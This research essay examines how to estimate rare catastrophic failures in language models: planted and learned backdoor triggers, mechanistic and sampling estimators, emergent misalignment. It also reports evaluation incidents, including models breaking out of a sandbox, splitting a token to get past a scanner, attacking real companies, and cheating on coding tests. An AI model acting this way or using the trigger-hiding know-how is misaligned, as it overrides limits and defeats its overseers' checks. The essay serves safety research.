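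The leap-year rule itself contains a counterexample. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 2100 will not be. The simpler rule "every fourth year" is always right between 1901 and 2099. If all the training examples came from that period, the century exception would never be active in training, so it would bring no benefit there. It would look just like a rule set to trigger on a future date, but it is correct, and removing it would make the model wrong about 2100.

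Some bad behavior, however, earns reward in training. One of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues examined had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by ending a program early so that the tests couldn't fail. Training can also reinforce a deceptive model's bad aims, as described in the previous section.

If a model's own stated aim is to write secure code and it then sabotages the code, its behaviour contradicts that aim. A developer could compare the model's description of what it would do in 2032 with what its internal computation implies. This works only if the model's stated aims cover the case and the developer can already work out what the model would do.

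Harmless rules can easily fail this test. If someone asks when leap years occur, a model may answer "every four years" and still correctly say that February 2100 has 28 days. Its behaviour is fine even though its description was incomplete. A model that promises to help with anything and then refuses to help with a nerve agent is also inconsistent, but it is right to refuse. Conversely, a harmful rule could pass the test if an attacker trained the model to state openly that it follows special instructions from 2032 onward, because its defection would then be consistent with what it says.

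A better test may be whether the condition is relevant to the task. The year determines how many days February has, and a child's age is a good reason to write more simply, but the year has no bearing on whether a program should accept database commands from strangers. To apply this test, the developer would keep the request the same, change only the condition, and ask whether the user would want a different answer. There are exceptions, since a new law or an expired certificate could justify different code in 2032. Someone would have to judge each condition individually, and a large model responds to too many conditions to make that practical.

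### Why a deliberate catastrophe might stand out

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by accident. If so, the developer may not have to classify conditional rules. A misfiring leap-year rule gives a wrong date, and a misfiring rule about children gives a physicist an explanation meant for a child, but neither produces a working plan for a doomsday device. In ARC's view, the developer doesn't need to calculate how often a benign model would fail by accident, only to notice that there are some conditions under which the model might deliberately act catastrophically.

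This argument holds when D consists of ordinary engineering projects, where nobody asks for anything harmful, but it is much weaker when D includes people who do. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but refuses to explain it already has most of what a catastrophe requires. The user's request supplies the goal, and a single failure of the refusal rule is then enough.

Models that have to think about adversaries raise a harder problem, even when every user is honest. The assistant in the earlier example defends computer networks by predicting what a hostile AI system would do. To predict well, it needs to choose targets, plan an attack and anticipate how the defenders will respond, just as a hostile system would. A feature that represents how lethal a design is would be equally ambiguous, because it would be needed both by an engineer trying to avoid lethal designs and by a saboteur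 looking for them.

In such a model, the parts of a catastrophe already work together, and the main safeguard is whatever marks the plan as a prediction about somebody else. Suppose this marking fails on one input in a trillion, and the assistant then carries out the attack it was asked to predict. Its accident rate is 10⁻¹², compared with 10⁻⁴⁰ for a model that needs 20 independent failures. The deceptive model in the earlier example, which misclassifies one test in a trillion as a real opportunity, also has a rate of 10⁻¹², so a perfect estimator would give the same answer for the assistant and the deceptive model.

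That answer would be a false alarm only if the developer took it as evidence of deception. It would be a correct estimate of risk, and the developer would have good reason not to release either model. But the useful model might be quite easy to fix. If a second, independent safeguard also failed once in a trillion inputs, its accident rate would fall to 10⁻²⁴. The deceptive model could get past both safeguards with one decision to defect, so its rate might hardly change. A developer could use this difference to tell the two models apart if the estimator could recognize whether the safeguards were independent.

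Tracing what a computation leads to may also help. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that continue an English text in French or German when they see a fixed trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch of language. Other features did, and removing them could suppress the switch. By analogy, finding the part of a model that reads the date, or the part that plans an attack, would show little unless the developer also found how it connects to the model's own actions. The researchers could observe the connection in their experiment because they knew the trigger and had prompts that contained it.

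It might also be impossible to separate the two kinds of planning with any practical test. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano compares this kind of problem to the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test for a smaller number a if dividing a to the power n by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do some rare composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because it has no repeated prime factor and because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore give the same test result for different reasons.

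Better tests than Fermat's can distinguish primes from composite numbers like 561. If n is prime, a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n only if the number itself leaves a remainder of 1 or n − 1. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, leaves 67, so 561 cannot be prime. Mathematicians found such tests only in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive them from the Fermat test. Similarly, a developer might understand how a model arrives at a plan of attack but have no test for whether the model is predicting the plan or pursuing it.

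Christiano knows of no clear example in which two different mechanisms give the same output and no efficient test can distinguish them. Even so, he sees only about a 20% chance of a general guarantee that such tests exist and are strong enough for ARC's purposes. His post is about an AI system that tampers with its sensors, but he adds that the same approach may apply to identifying models that turn on their developers. If no efficient test can distinguish a particular pair of mechanisms, interpreting the network more closely will not distinguish them either.

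## Testing estimators where the true rate is known

Nobody knows a real model's true catastrophe rate, so nobody can check an estimate of it. Researchers can instead test an estimator on a harmless stand-in for the catastrophe that is too rare for ordinary testing but common enough to count with much more computation. They run the estimator with only a small amount of computation and compare its estimate with the count.

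Wu and Hilton tested estimators against known rates on three small transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots, with one, two and four layers. For any input, these models give each of the 48,262 tokens in their vocabulary a score, called a logit, and output the token with the highest one. Wu and Hilton used the output of one particular target token as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, jumbled English words, and capital letters after "He screamed:". Each distribution drew its tokens independently, which makes the exact probability of any input easy to calculate. To find the true rates, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 targets per distribution with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

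Each estimator had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. Even the most common target would appear less than once on average in that many runs, so naive sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test.

### Two ways to search for failing inputs

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) starts with inputs from D. For each input it calculates the gradient of the target's logit, which predicts roughly how much the logit would change if a given token stood at a given position. Averaging these predictions over a batch of 256 inputs gives every token a score s at every position. ITGIS draws the next batch from a new distribution, in which the probability of each token is proportional to

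p × exp(s/T),

where p is the token's probability under D and T controls how strongly the scores count. It does this for 256 batches and updates the scores after each one. It reweights each success in the usual way for importance sampling, and the estimate is the average over all the inputs.

ITGIS still chooses each token separately, so it can miss combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead starts with a whole input and repeatedly picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule makes it sample inputs in proportion to their probability under D multiplied by exp(logit/T). MHIS discards a warm-up period and then averages weighted successes as ITGIS does. It used about 98,000 runs, including the warm-up.

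Like any importance sampling, both methods return zero if they find no failing input.

### Estimating from recombined activations

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) uses the network's last internal activations, a list of 512 numbers that determines the logits. It doesn't need a failing input.

1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from D and record these activations.
2. Rescale them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
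3. Find the smallest departure from the average that would make the model output the target, and call its direction d.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part along d and a remainder.
5. Combine every part along d with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and calculate the share that would produce the target.

Sorting the parts along d means the last step takes little compute. This step applies the presumption of independence, since it treats the two parts as independent although the rescaling only guarantees that they are uncorrelated.

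QLD gains most when both parts contribute equally to the output. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two normally distributed quantities. If the target depends on only one of them, recombining doesn't help, and an event with probability 10⁻⁸ takes about 100 million samples to detect. About 10,000 samples are enough if the target depends equally on both, and about 28,000 if one counts twice as much as the other.

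Wu and Hilton also tried a simpler method, Gaussian logit difference (GLD), which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

### The ranking

If p is the true rate and q the estimate, the score was the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every raw estimate x to axᶜ + b. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on other targets whose true rates they knew. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row shows the loss for the best constant guess, which is about the best that naive sampling could achieve in this range.

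| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size, though not on every distribution. With Spanish text and the one-layer model, QLD outperformed both alternatives. Even the best estimators were imprecise, since a loss of 1.48 is what an estimator would get if all its estimates were about 11 times too high. Many more samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that QLD's independence assumption was the main problem.

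QLD was the method based on ARC's ideas, and Matolcsi reads the paper as a negative result for those ideas, though not a conclusive one, because these were only the first experiments. Wu and Hilton call QLD an early proof of concept. They remain interested in such methods because importance sampling offers no new way to make a model safer. Lowering an importance-sampling estimate means finding failing inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. ARC's post on the experiment, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, adds that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS. The researchers did not try any, so QLD may be further behind the best sampling methods than the table suggests.

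Matolcsi's reading seems right for this experiment, but none of the three models contained a deliberate trigger. Their targets were just unusual outputs, and the gradient of the logit evidently helped the search. It might not help if a trigger were well hidden.

The ranking also depends on how the estimates are scored. Parulekar and Liu reran the comparison in 2026 and objected to the adjustment axᶜ + b, because a developer wouldn't know any true rates to fit it to. They scored raw estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their new method came first on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than the new method, because QLD's errors are mostly overestimates.

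The new method also works on the final activations, but it splits the rare event into more likely steps. If one activation in ten comes within a certain distance of the target, one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on for eight levels, the probability is 10⁻⁸. However, the method may count activations that no real input could cause. Parulekar and Liu also point out that the "true" rates are uncertain. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four hits, so the standard error is about 48% of the rate.

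### Rare answers to known prompts

Wu and Hilton varied the input and kept the model deterministic. Most of the 2026 work on larger models instead fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's random sampling of words produces a harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with an unsafe version of the model. They create this version by adding the average difference between the model's activations on unsafe and safe examples to its activations while it writes. This makes harmful answers common, and the researchers reweight the samples to estimate their probability in the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling, for example 500 samples for probabilities of about one in 10,000. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt, which is too few to confirm much smaller probabilities, such as their estimate of 5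 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4.

Pernice and Aranguri, in the post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the logits of the model Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request and extrapolate to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original's share grows, though this is an empirical pattern that may fail elsewhere. If a blend complies 10% of the time at a share of 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the line gives 0.001% for the original model, at a share of 1. The 30× in the title comes from a test of sorting prompts, not of how accurate the estimated rates are. None of the prompts had produced compliance in 100 answers, and the method had to separate those that would produce some in 100,000 from those that wouldn't.

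*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method for forecasting how many harmful requests a model will answer if an attacker tries each one N times. SABER assumes that the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that the model still resists shrinks in proportion to N^−α, where α is a parameter of that distribution. If the model resists 40% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, it resists about 16% after 1,000. With 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Each attempt can reword the attack, so SABER covers some variation in the input, but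 only the variation that the attack method generates.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) ran the strictest check in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, obtaining independent reference rates for more than 300 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹. Their method alters the model's weights until the event becomes common, then reweights the samples to correct for the change. In their most verifiable tests, on events rarer than 10⁻⁷, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, including the compute used to alter the weights. On the small model GPT-2, 95% of its estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average.

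These are useful advances for ordinary misuse, but they don't reach an unseen trigger. The failure rate over D is

Σ D(x) × r(x),

where r(x) is the probability of a harmful answer to prompt x. The new methods mostly improve the estimate of r(x) for prompts the developer already has, not for a trigger missing from them. Making an unsafe version of the model wouldn't help, because even if that version defected on an ordinary prompt, the reweighting would correctly show that the original almost never does.

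Forecasts for unseen prompts also depend on the input distribution. Angell and colleagues used a random sample from a set of reworded prompts to predict the worst prompt in that set. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the chance of a policy violation over a stated mix of ordinary and adversarial users, so the estimate depends on what those users type.

### A test with a hidden trigger

Testing an estimator that never samples the trigger requires a model that has a trigger. The tester must know how often the input distribution D produces the trigger, and the estimator must have almost no chance of sampling it.

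One possible design uses project descriptions with blanks that D fills at random. The tester chooses k properties, such as a bridge being in a port city or an inspection falling on a certain date, and makes each true of one description in 100. The model writes a harmless code word if all k properties hold and gives normal advice otherwise. C flags the code word.

If the blanks are independent, a trigger with k properties appears with probability (1/100)ᵏ. This is 10⁻⁶ for three properties, 10⁻¹⁰ for five and 10⁻²⁰ for ten. The estimator receives the model's weights, the definition of D, and C, but not the list of properties or the examples that planted the trigger. With five properties and 65,536 draws from D, the chance that at least one draw contains the trigger is about seven in a million.

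The tester can then add correlation without changing how often each property appears. With probability c, D makes a single draw for all the properties, so that they all hold one time in 100 and otherwise none does. The rest of the time it fills the blanks independently. The correlation between any two properties is then c, and the trigger's probability is

c/100 + (1 − c)(1/100)ᵏ.

With five properties, a correlation of 0.0001 raises the probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁶. In a million descriptions, each pair of properties would appear together about 101 times instead of 100, so counting pairs wouldn't reveal the change. An estimator that uses the definition of D should account for the correlation. The tester could also make two of the properties incompatible, and then the correct estimate is zero even though the model still has the trigger.

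Control models would show whether the estimator also reports danger in models that have none. Some controls should have no trigger, and others should use the same k properties for something harmless, such as adding a safety note when all of them hold, so that the estimator must identify what the combination does. The training setup should also vary across controls. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how additional training changed a model's weights. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. A rescaling step removed these false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that comparison.

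### Checking the true rate

The formula gives the probability that D produces the trigger. The failure rate may be higher, because near misses can also set off the behavior. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, notes this problem. Suppose the model writes the code word on 1% of descriptions that have exactly four of the five properties. Such descriptions make up about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of D, so they add 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the failure rate, making it six times the rate the tester intended. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), false activations became rarer as triggers grew from one word to five, but leveled off at about 0.1% of ordinary queries.

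The tester knows the properties, so they can write descriptions with any four of them and measure these near misses directly. Descriptions with none of the properties are harder to test because they make up 95% of D. Showing that they contribute less than 10⁻¹⁰ to the failure rate would take nearly 30 billion runs without a failure. With a budget like Wu and Hilton's, the tester can therefore confirm a trained model's rate only down to about 10⁻⁹.

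To reach lower rates, the tester could write the trigger check into the weights by hand and make it the only part of the network that can produce the code word. The true rate would then be known exactly, but the model would be less realistic.

### Why a guided search may find nothing

Suppose a single neuron checks for the trigger, like the earlier password neuron, and outputs zero unless all five of its detectors fire. Its output is then the same for an input with four matches as for one with none, and the gradient through it is zero for both. ITGIS and MHIS would have no information about which tokens to change, so they would find the trigger no faster than random guessing.

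*What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) calculates that about ln(2/δ)/ρ guesses are enough if a share ρ of the candidate triggers work and the searcher accepts a failure probability of δ. For ρ = 10⁻¹⁰ and δ = 10%, that is 30 billion candidates, and the searcher may have to try each on several inputs. If each matching property raised the code word's logit a little, the searcher could find the properties one at a time, in about 500 tries.

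The same problem affects methods that approach a rare event through intermediate levels. Yang and colleagues explain that a yes-or-no definition of the event can't guide a search before the event occurs, so the search also needs a signal that distinguishes near misses from everything else.

QLD would fail here too. It recombines activations from the end of the network, where the neuron's contribution is zero in every sample, so no recombination could switch the neuron on. An estimator would have to recombine the activations of all five detectors in the earlier layer, where they are still separate. Even there, splitting the activations into two parts, as QLD does, would barely be enough, because in the best case the 4.3 billion combinations would contain a trigger of probability 10⁻¹⁰ about 0.4 times on average. ARC mentions modeling activations layer by layer as a direction for future methods.

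Real backdoors may be less abrupt than this neuron. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested image classifiers with planted triggers by shifting the internal features of ordinary images step by step in the direction associated with the backdoor. The probability of the attacker's chosen label rose smoothly. A search that follows such a slope might find the trigger. The tester should therefore measure how the model responds to one, two, three and four matches. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether an estimator had identified the full combination or had only followed the model's response to partial matches.

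### Planted triggers and learned ones

The experiments on planted backdoors suggested that a planted trigger may be easier to find than one that a model develops in ordinary training. Testers usually plant a trigger by briefly giving the model extra training on many similar examples, which can change the weights in a distinctive way. They also choose trigger properties that are easy to state, and the network has no other use for their combination. If the model learned the trigger in ordinary training, testers may have no clean earlier version to compare it with.

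An estimator that passes the test might therefore still miss a learned trigger. Failing would usually be stronger evidence than passing, since a method that can't find five simple properties is unlikely to find something subtler. One exception is a method that monitors training, which would miss a check written into the finished weights. To test it fairly, the tester would have to plant the trigger through training and provide a record of the whole process.

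The tester could also let a model learn a rare rule because the rule is useful. For example, a model trained on correct calendars to name the day after a given date needs the century exception to the leap-year rule. The exception changes the answer for three of the 146,097 days in the calendar's 400-year cycle, so if D draws dates uniformly, the model should use it with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Requiring other rare conditions as well would lower the rate. This would test whether an estimator can find a condition that was useful in ordinary training, but not whether it can find one that a model has reason to hide.

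### What researchers have published

Nobody appears to have published a test that combines a hidden trigger of several parts, a known failure rate, matched controls and an estimator that never samples the trigger, though the pieces exist separately. Wu and Hilton's benchmark has known rates over random inputs but no planted trigger, and Yang and colleagues have known rates for fixed prompts. Work on sleeper agents uses planted triggers and clean models, but it tests whether a method can detect or recover the trigger and doesn't estimate how often D produces it. *Collaborative Shadows* (2025) derives a formula for the chance that all the parts of a combined trigger appear by accident, and finds that this chance falls steeply as the number of parts grows.

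ARC's method for random networks is not ready to be tested against a known failure rate. According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the method has good guarantees only before training begins.

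## Triggers that nobody planned

A model with no bad aims and no planted backdoor can still fail if its inputs change after testing to include ones the tests never contained. Hilton gives this kind of change as the main reason for estimating tiny probabilities, because a failure that is extremely rare on current inputs can become much more common when the inputs change.

A model can start misbehaving because the world has changed, because it has new tools or longer tasks, or because training unintentionally taught it to misbehave under a particular condition.

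### News from after the training data

Models are less accurate about recent events partly because their training data has an end date. In *RealFactBench* (2025), a test of fact-checking, GPT-4o reached 70.07% accuracy on material from before 2024 but only 48.74% on more recent material. The drop reflects missing information rather than a switch to bad behavior, though the recent items may also have been harder in other ways.

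An outdated answer can be catastrophic. Suppose the engineering assistant recommends a certain pressure valve in one request out of 10,000, and a year after release the manufacturer changes the valve so that installing it the usual way can blow up a chemical plant. The model and D stay the same, but an up-to-date C now flags the recommendation, so the failure rate rises from zero to one in 10,000. No estimator could have found this trigger in the network, because the network contains no rule about the new valve.

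A model could also respond to how recent an input is. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after the models' training data ended. They planted this backdoor on purpose, but it needed no code word or stated date, so ordinary news would eventually set it off.

Such a rule requires the model to represent roughly where its knowledge ends. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. They gave models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of past forms such as "was" with those of present and future forms such as "is" and "will". They took the first year for which the past forms were less likely as the model's implicit current year. In 13 models without assistant training, it was on average about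 10 months away from the end of the training data. They also asked models directly for the current year, but the answers were consistent only after assistant training.

The two measures differ when a developer tries to change the date. Stating a different year in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, changed the year the model gave in 94.6% of cases but changed the implicit year in only 1.7%. Further training on text with shifted years moved the implicit year to the target in one of eight models.

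A model told in its prompt that the year is 2032 may therefore repeat that date and still use the future tense for 2030. If a failure depended on the implicit year, a test with an altered date would miss it, even if every detail in the test matched that date. Changing the network's activations may work better. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the activations that largely controlled tense. A developer could try to use it to simulate a later date, though a direction that controls tense may not control a failure triggered by future news.

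This type of trigger would at least appear quickly. The year the model assumes it is stays near the end of its training data, so news from the first weeks after release could already count as the future. A developer who kept testing on current requests would soon include some of this news, which would be missing from an archive of last year's requests.

### New tools and longer tasks

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill, a model must break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs of such exercises in which Claude models attacked real organizations. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company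 that helped run the tests.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with a matching name. It extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

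The same actions would have been harmless against a simulated target and might have earned a good score, but this target was a real system. The designers believed that the environment was sealed, so their input distribution D in effect assigned zero probability to the model encountering a real system.

Anthropic saw no evidence that a model was pursuing its own goal, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That assessment fits the internal model best. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the company was real and continued. Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.7 assuming the company was part of the exercise, but describes that reasoning in only two of the runs.

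Mythos 5 did harm because it mistook a real situation for a test, the opposite of the mistake that would expose a deceptive model. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet connection was real. It then decided that the connection was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The model may have implicitly assumed that the current year was near the end of its training data, but Anthropic does not report why the date seemed suspicious.

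Anthropic found these six runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, a rate of about one in 23,500. If runs failed independently at that rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain no failures about 96% of the time. But the failures were not independent, since four came from one scenario in which the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. The rate is weak evidence of how often models would attack real systems in a different set of scenarios.

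A mechanistic estimate over sealed environments would not have helped much either, because the model may use the same computation to attack a simulated server as a real one. The developer could instead widen D by placing a realistic decoy outside the stated limits of the exercise and counting how often the model attacks it. To think of this test, the developer only has to suspect that the environment might leak.

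Longer tasks can expose failures in a similar way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, users had told it to post results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions through GitHub. The model searched for an hour before finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to block outside access), then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

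In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program ran. It explained this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so the incident involved no hidden plan.

The length of a task can raise the failure rate by itself. If each attempt to get past a barrier has a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 1% in a test that allows 10 attempts and 63% in a task that allows 1,000. The real increase may be larger. OpenAI reports that this model kept trying where its predecessors stopped, and that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The failure rate on long tasks therefore can't be estimated just by multiplying the rate from short tasks by the number of steps.

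The starting prompt could be the same in both cases, but everything the model reads later differs, including the results of its own actions. For a model that works for days, the input distribution D has to describe whole sequences of events, so a sample of opening requests is not enough.

### Conditions learned by accident

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model (giving it a short round of extra training) on one narrow bad habit can make it misbehave much more widely. They trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It depended partly on the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o rose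 from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training data contained secure code, or insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues retested the teaching version with GPT-4.1. Ordinary questions still produced almost no misaligned answers, but when the researchers presented the questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. In GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same wording. The original result was therefore correct for the questions tested, none of which mentioned a class.

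In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless recipes for other food. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Adding "in the maritime industry" to a question about how to make a quick buck raised the rate from zero to 4.3%. The model had learned to associate the sea with misbehavior in general, although its training data contained only recipes.

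Common remedies reduced the problem but also made it harder to see. One is to mix the bad examples with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string. Another remedy is to train on good conversations afterwards. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the coding prompt fell sharply, to 0.41%, but was still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

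These experiments used small amounts of fine-tuning on deliberately bad data. For a more realistic case, Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training removed their misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the models acted as agents.

Fishing and coding are common topics, so these triggers, though rare, would appear in a large random sample of real requests. The researchers' standard test missed them because it consisted of eight fixed questions. Other learned triggers are much harder to guess. One experiment paired 90 answers consistent with Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, with an unusual formatting instruction. After training on these and 3,000 ordinary examples, the model took on Hitler's persona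 and became broadly misaligned when given that instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the odd behavior look requested. Their instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, even with the unusual formatting, but with the inoculation prompt they did so almost every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, although it means the opposite and a developer would be unlikely to list it as a trigger.

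The persona data comes from a December 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*. In an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the bad behavior by generalizing, since neither appears in the training data. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film.

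Checking the training data for bad examples would not reveal this backdoor, because the data contains none. Microsoft's scanner would also have trouble finding it, since the scanner relies on a model having memorized its trigger. But a developer who drew the year at random from 1950 to 2050 would use 1984 in about one of every 101 tests, without knowing anything about the films.

Commercial models have also learned unintended triggers, although the known examples are mostly less harmful. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", said the sum was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They attribute such failures to accidental patterns that models learn when developers combine training data from separate collections, each with its own purpose.

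The researchers could check this explanation on Tülu3 because its developers have published its training data. About 250 examples taught the model to reject questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. It then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained versions with fewer of these examples, or with added examples about true inventions, the model rejected true facts less often.

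Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF to find such failures before release. It describes prompts by their features, such as formal vocabulary or a restriction on the answer's format. Another model writes prompts that combine random features, a judge scores the answers, and features that led to bad answers become more likely to be used in the next round. A typical run uses 360 prompts a round for up to 20 rounds. SURF found failures in all seven models tested, but at different rates. In searches for unjustified refusals, all of the final 75 prompts produced one on Haiku 4.5, compared with about 1% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates measure how well the search succeeded, not how often ordinary users would see the failures.

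### What an unplanned trigger leaves to find

Nobody chose these accidental triggers to be hard for a developer to produce, and many cover a broad range of inputs. When Murray and colleagues reworded their best prompts in 20 ways, the failure rates generally stayed in the tens of percent. SURF could also improve its prompts step by step, because partial matches produced somewhat bad answers. The same search would fail against a trigger that checks for the factors of RSA-2048, because partial matches would have no effect. Widening D therefore works much better against accidental triggers than against planted ones like this, even if the developer has only a vague idea of what might go wrong.

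However, some responses to deception work only if the model has a plan. For example, one approach the Alignment Research Center hopes will work is to use whatever information the model has about a future opportunity to misbehave. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes may have no such information, because it need not expect anyone to mention a fishing trip. It also doesn't have to decide whether it is being tested, so the developer can't count on it getting this wrong.

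The model's internal computation may still contain useful evidence. In emergent misalignment, one cue makes many kinds of bad behavior more likely at once, and a mechanistic estimator could look for that common cause. Dubiński and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different directions in a model's activations. Asking the model how harmful it is may also help. Dubiński and colleagues cite a finding by Vaugrante and colleagues that emergently misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful than they did before becoming misaligned, which a deceptive model would have good reason not to do. But the self-rating might depend on the same cue as the behavior, so the developer would have to ask in many contexts.

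Training data is another source of evidence. Murray and colleagues also built TURF, a tool that starts from a bad answer, retrieves the 1,000 most similar features of answers in the training data, and counts which features their prompts share. When Tülu3 wrote code for a question that didn't call for any, TURF traced this to formal vocabulary, which appeared in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. For example, the training data contains about 2,000 uses of the word "elucidate", 85% of them in a single coding dataset. If a deceptive model chose its trigger by reasoning about its situation, the training data might contain no such group of examples.

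### Estimating again after release

After release, the developer can repeat the estimate using recent requests as the new D. The repeated estimates reflect gradual changes in what users ask, so the developer may be able to retrain the model before a failure becomes common. The developer also no longer has to invent articles from the future, because new requests contain real ones.

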